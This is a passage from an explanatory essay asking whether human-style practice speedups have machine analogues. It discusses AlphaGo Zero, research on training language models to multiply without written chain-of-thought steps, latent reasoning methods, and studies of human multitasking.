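A network can learn to do quickly much of what a slower process does, but the comparison with people fails in two ways. An adult who remembers that 6 and 9 make 15 no longer counts to get the answer, while AlphaGo Zero kept its search and played far better with it than without it. And the slower process was a search that programmers wrote for games with known rules, not general reasoning.

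AlphaGo Zero also learned some things in an unusual order. Ladders, which are sequences of captures that can run right across the board, are among the first things human beginners learn. Silver and colleagues were surprised that the program learned them only much later in training. A person can follow a ladder by repeating one simple step, which is probably much easier than learning to recognise at a glance how it will end.

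### Taking away the written steps

Language models are a closer parallel, because the model itself uses the slow method when it writes a chain of thought. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, trained models to answer without these written steps by removing them a few at a time.

To multiply 12 by 34, a model might first write 48 + 360 and then the answer, 408. The researchers had it write each number backwards, because it is easier to start with the units. They first trained the model with all the working shown. Then they deleted the working a little at a time, starting from the beginning, and continued training until only the question and the answer remained. Deleting the steps twice as fast, or starting from the end, gave worse results.

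They compared this with two other methods, one that kept the written steps and one that trained only on questions and answers from the start. These are the percentages of products that GPT-2 Small, a model with 117 million parameters, got completely right:

| Digits in each number | With written steps | Ordinary training, no steps | Steps gradually removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 29 | 100 |
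| 5 | 100 | 1 | 95 |
| 7 | 100 | 0 | 95 |
| 9 | 100 | 0 | 99 |

With nine digits, the intermediate steps take 246 tokens, and a model that no longer had to write them out answered 11 times as fast. The method reached its limit at 11 digits, where the model couldn't learn to do every step without writing it out. When it left only some of the steps unwritten, it could still get over 70 per cent of the answers right, four times as fast as when it wrote out everything.

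The results were much less impressive on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in words:

| Model | With written steps | Ordinary training, no steps | Steps gradually removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 41 | 13 | 30 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 44 | 17 | 35 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 74 | 28 | 31 |
| Mistral 7B | 68 | 38 | 51 |

Gradual removal beat ordinary training for all four models, but for Phi-3 it gained only 3 percentage points and left it 43 points below its score with written steps. One plausible reason is that each word problem may need a different sequence of steps, whereas long multiplication always uses the same ones. This kind of consistency matters for human practice too.

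### Why ordinary training fails at multiplication

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, looked inside small two-layer transformers trained from scratch in both ways to multiply four-digit numbers. With gradual removal, the network got every test answer right. With ordinary training, it got about 81 per cent of individual digits right but only about 1 per cent of whole answers. A 12-layer network did no better.

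Ordinary training doesn't always fail this badly. Deng and colleagues' GPT-2 Small solved 29 per cent of four-digit problems, perhaps because it had already learned from other text and trained on ten times as many sums. They also cite a model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95 per cent without written steps.

The middle digits cause the trouble. If we number the digits of a and b from the right, starting at 0, the column sum for digit k of the answer is

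s(k) = Σ aᵢ × bⱼ, over all pairs with i + j = k

The digit in column k is the last digit of the total when s(k) is added to the carry from the previous column. For 12 × 34, the units column is 2 × 4, or 8. The tens column is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4, or 10, so we write 0 and carry 1. The hundreds column is 1 × 3 plus the carry, or 4, and the answer is 408. With four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right depends on four products in its own column and can depend, through the carry, on six more from the columns to its right.

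Under ordinary training, the network learned the first two digits and the last one almost at once, and the third later. It never learned the four in between, even after 60 passes through the data. Bai and colleagues describe the network as stuck in a local optimum, where no small change to the weights would help.

The network trained by gradual removal learned to collect the products. Its first layer picked out pairs of digits and stored information about their products at earlier positions in the text. When the network wrote a digit of the answer, its second layer retrieved the products needed for that digit. The network represented digits with sines and cosines, as the networks that learned addition do.

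The researchers then trained a network without any written steps but added a term to the loss that rewarded it for predicting the running total, s(k) plus the carry, at each digit. This network reached 99 per cent. Two layers were therefore enough, and ordinary training had failed to find the right weights.

A child who practises gets faster by repeating a slow method that already gives the right answer. The network under ordinary training had no such method to start from, and more repetition did not give it one. A person or another program had to provide the intermediate results.

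*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) traces the difficulty to writing the problem on a single line. If the products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, as in long multiplication on squared paper, each step depends only on nearby cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. But only someone who already understands long multiplication would know to choose the grid, so here too a person supplies a large part of the method.

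### Reasoning in hidden steps

Distillation trains a model to give directly the answers that a slower process produced. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), an early attempt to do this for chains of thought, Deng and colleagues trained a network to predict, from the question alone, the internal states of a model that writes out its working. They compare this to people who have internalised a concept and go straight to the conclusion. With GPT-2 Small, the method got 97 per cent of four-digit multiplications right but only 10 per cent of five-digit ones.

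Some later methods keep the separate steps but pass lists of numbers between them instead of written tokens. *SIM-CoT* (2025) compares several of these methods. Coconut trains the model only on whether its final answer is right, while CODI trains it to imitate a whole course of written reasoning. *SIM-CoT* adds a training target for every hidden step, which makes training more stable. This fits what Bai and colleagues found when they gave their network the running totals.

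Removing the written steps makes a model's reasoning much harder to check, even if accuracy stays the same. A person can read a written chain of thought and find the line where it went wrong, though the chain may not describe everything the model did. A model that answers directly also can't take extra steps when a problem is difficult, because every pass goes through the same number of layers. The third step of the argument is therefore right about one tradeoff, which is that language models can often answer faster without written steps but tend to lose accuracy when problems vary.

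### Doing two things at once

People who have practised a task can often do a second one at the same time, which beginners usually can't. Musslick, Saxe and colleagues, in *On the Rational Boundedness of Cognitive Control*, connect this to how the brain represents tasks. Tasks that share a representation are quicker to learn, because learning one helps with the other, but they interfere when done at once. Separate representations avoid this but take more training.

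Suppose someone has to say aloud the digit on a left-hand screen and press the key that matches the digit on a right-hand screen. In a very simple network with a shared representation, both screens feed the same neuron, whose output controls both the voice and the hand. If the left screen shows 3 and the right one is blank, the output is 3 and the voice says "three". If the right screen shows 5 at the same time, the neuron adds its inputs and outputs 8, so both responses are wrong.

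The network can still do both tasks, one at a time, by blocking the other task's screen and response. On this theory, such blocking is the main job of cognitive control, the deliberate attention that beginners need. If each screen has its own neuron, one neuron outputs 3 and the other outputs 5, so the network can give both responses at once.

We can put invented numbers on the cost. If learning to recognise the digits takes 1,000 trials and connecting them to a response takes 100, the two designs need

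shared: 1,000 + 2 × 100 = 1,200 trials

separate: 2 × (1,000 + 100) = 2,200 trials

If each trial takes a second, and doing the tasks together saves a second each time, the separate design makes up for its extra training after 1,000 uses. A saved script likewise makes up for the time spent writing it after enough uses. *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020) models an ideal learner that decides whether to use the separate design by weighing faster learning against the time it could save by working in parallel.

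A beginner should therefore use the same representations for both tasks, and someone who often needs to do both at once should eventually develop separate ones. Practice would then form modules, which would fit the finding that visual and motor regions of the brain became more independent as people practised sequences of key presses.

In 1975 Shaffer reported that people can learn fairly easily to repeat speech aloud while copying a text on a typewriter. Reading a text aloud while typing dictated speech is much harder. Both pairs of tasks use the eyes, ears, voice and hands, but in the harder pair each task has to convert between sound and spelling, so the two need the same representations for different words.

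The mathematical work supports the tradeoff mostly in simple cases, such as the toy networks that Petri, Musslick and Cohen use. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) also found it in deeper networks with more complicated tasks. In those networks, practising the tasks one at a time led to shared representations, while practising them together led to separate ones. If people work the same way, a lot of practice on each task alone may not be enough for them to do the tasks at the same time.

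*Cognitive Capacity Limits Are Remediated by Practice-Induced Plasticity* suggests another explanation for the improvement. It reports that practice and multitasking change how strongly the putamen, a structure deep in the brain, influences a region that helps choose between actions. People may be bad at doing two things at once partly because this route is slow to activate the right response, and practice could speed it up without separating any representations.

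AlphaGo Zero shows that sharing can also be better after training. Using a single network to both suggest moves and predict the winner raised its rating by about 600 points over a version with separate networks. Silver and colleagues attribute some of the gain to more efficient computation, but more of it to a common representation that serves both purposes. Both jobs concern the same position, so they don't conflict like the tasks in our example with the screens, which need different digits.

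Language models have less reason than people to separate tasks. Someone who wants two translations at once can run two copies of the model, which takes more computation but no more training. Interference could still matter within a single pass, and Han and colleagues favour this explanation for the specialised neurons they found.

### Other ways for a machine to gain speed

A person needs less time and attention for a sum after practising it, but a language model's computation per token stays nearly the same however often it has seen the problem. GPT-2 Small uses about 234 million FLOP per token, so writing the 246 tokens of working and the 19 tokens of output for a nine-digit multiplication takes about 62 billion FLOP. Without the working, it takes about 4.4 billion FLOP, and repetition won't reduce that figure unless a developer trains a smaller model for the task.

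Copying also changes when a fast routine is worth building. Each pianist has to practise a piece herself, even if many others have already learned it, but a developer can train one model and run a million copies. Even a small saving per answer can therefore justify a lot of training. If the new routine turns out worse, the developer can go back to the old weights, whereas the people in the letter-search experiments could not simply return to how they had searched as beginners.

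Engineers can record every weight and activation in a network, though they can't yet explain most of them. People usually can't inspect their own skills. The typists, for example, couldn't place letters on a blank keyboard. Developers might therefore find a procedure in a network's weights and rewrite it as code, which nobody can do with a pianist's fingering.

Often there is no need to look inside a learned procedure, because the machine can write or call a program instead. A processor multiplies two nine-digit numbers with a single instruction, so nobody who only wanted the product would spend weeks training a network to do it directly. The introductory article *general intelligence* suggests that an AI system might give itself specialised algorithms for programming, while people have to adapt abilities that evolved for other purposes. This makes the fourth step of the argument too narrow,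 since a general machine that needs speed may build a specialised routine, but that routine could be an explicit program.

The second of our three questions is when a learned procedure is better than an explicit program. We can't answer it from human practice, because the child's counting and the adult's recall are both learned procedures, and practice never turns either into a program that runs on its own. Anderson describes practised rules as "compiled", but that word makes the change sound more like programming than it is.

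The brain's reading region shows that a general learner can acquire a specialised part for a task that evolution never prepared it for, so the designer of a general system doesn't have to build in every specialised module at the start. It is harder to tell whether the learner needs such a part, because a fast routine could use neurons that also do other work. The multiplication networks can't settle this, because they learned only multiplication and had no other skills to keep separate from it.
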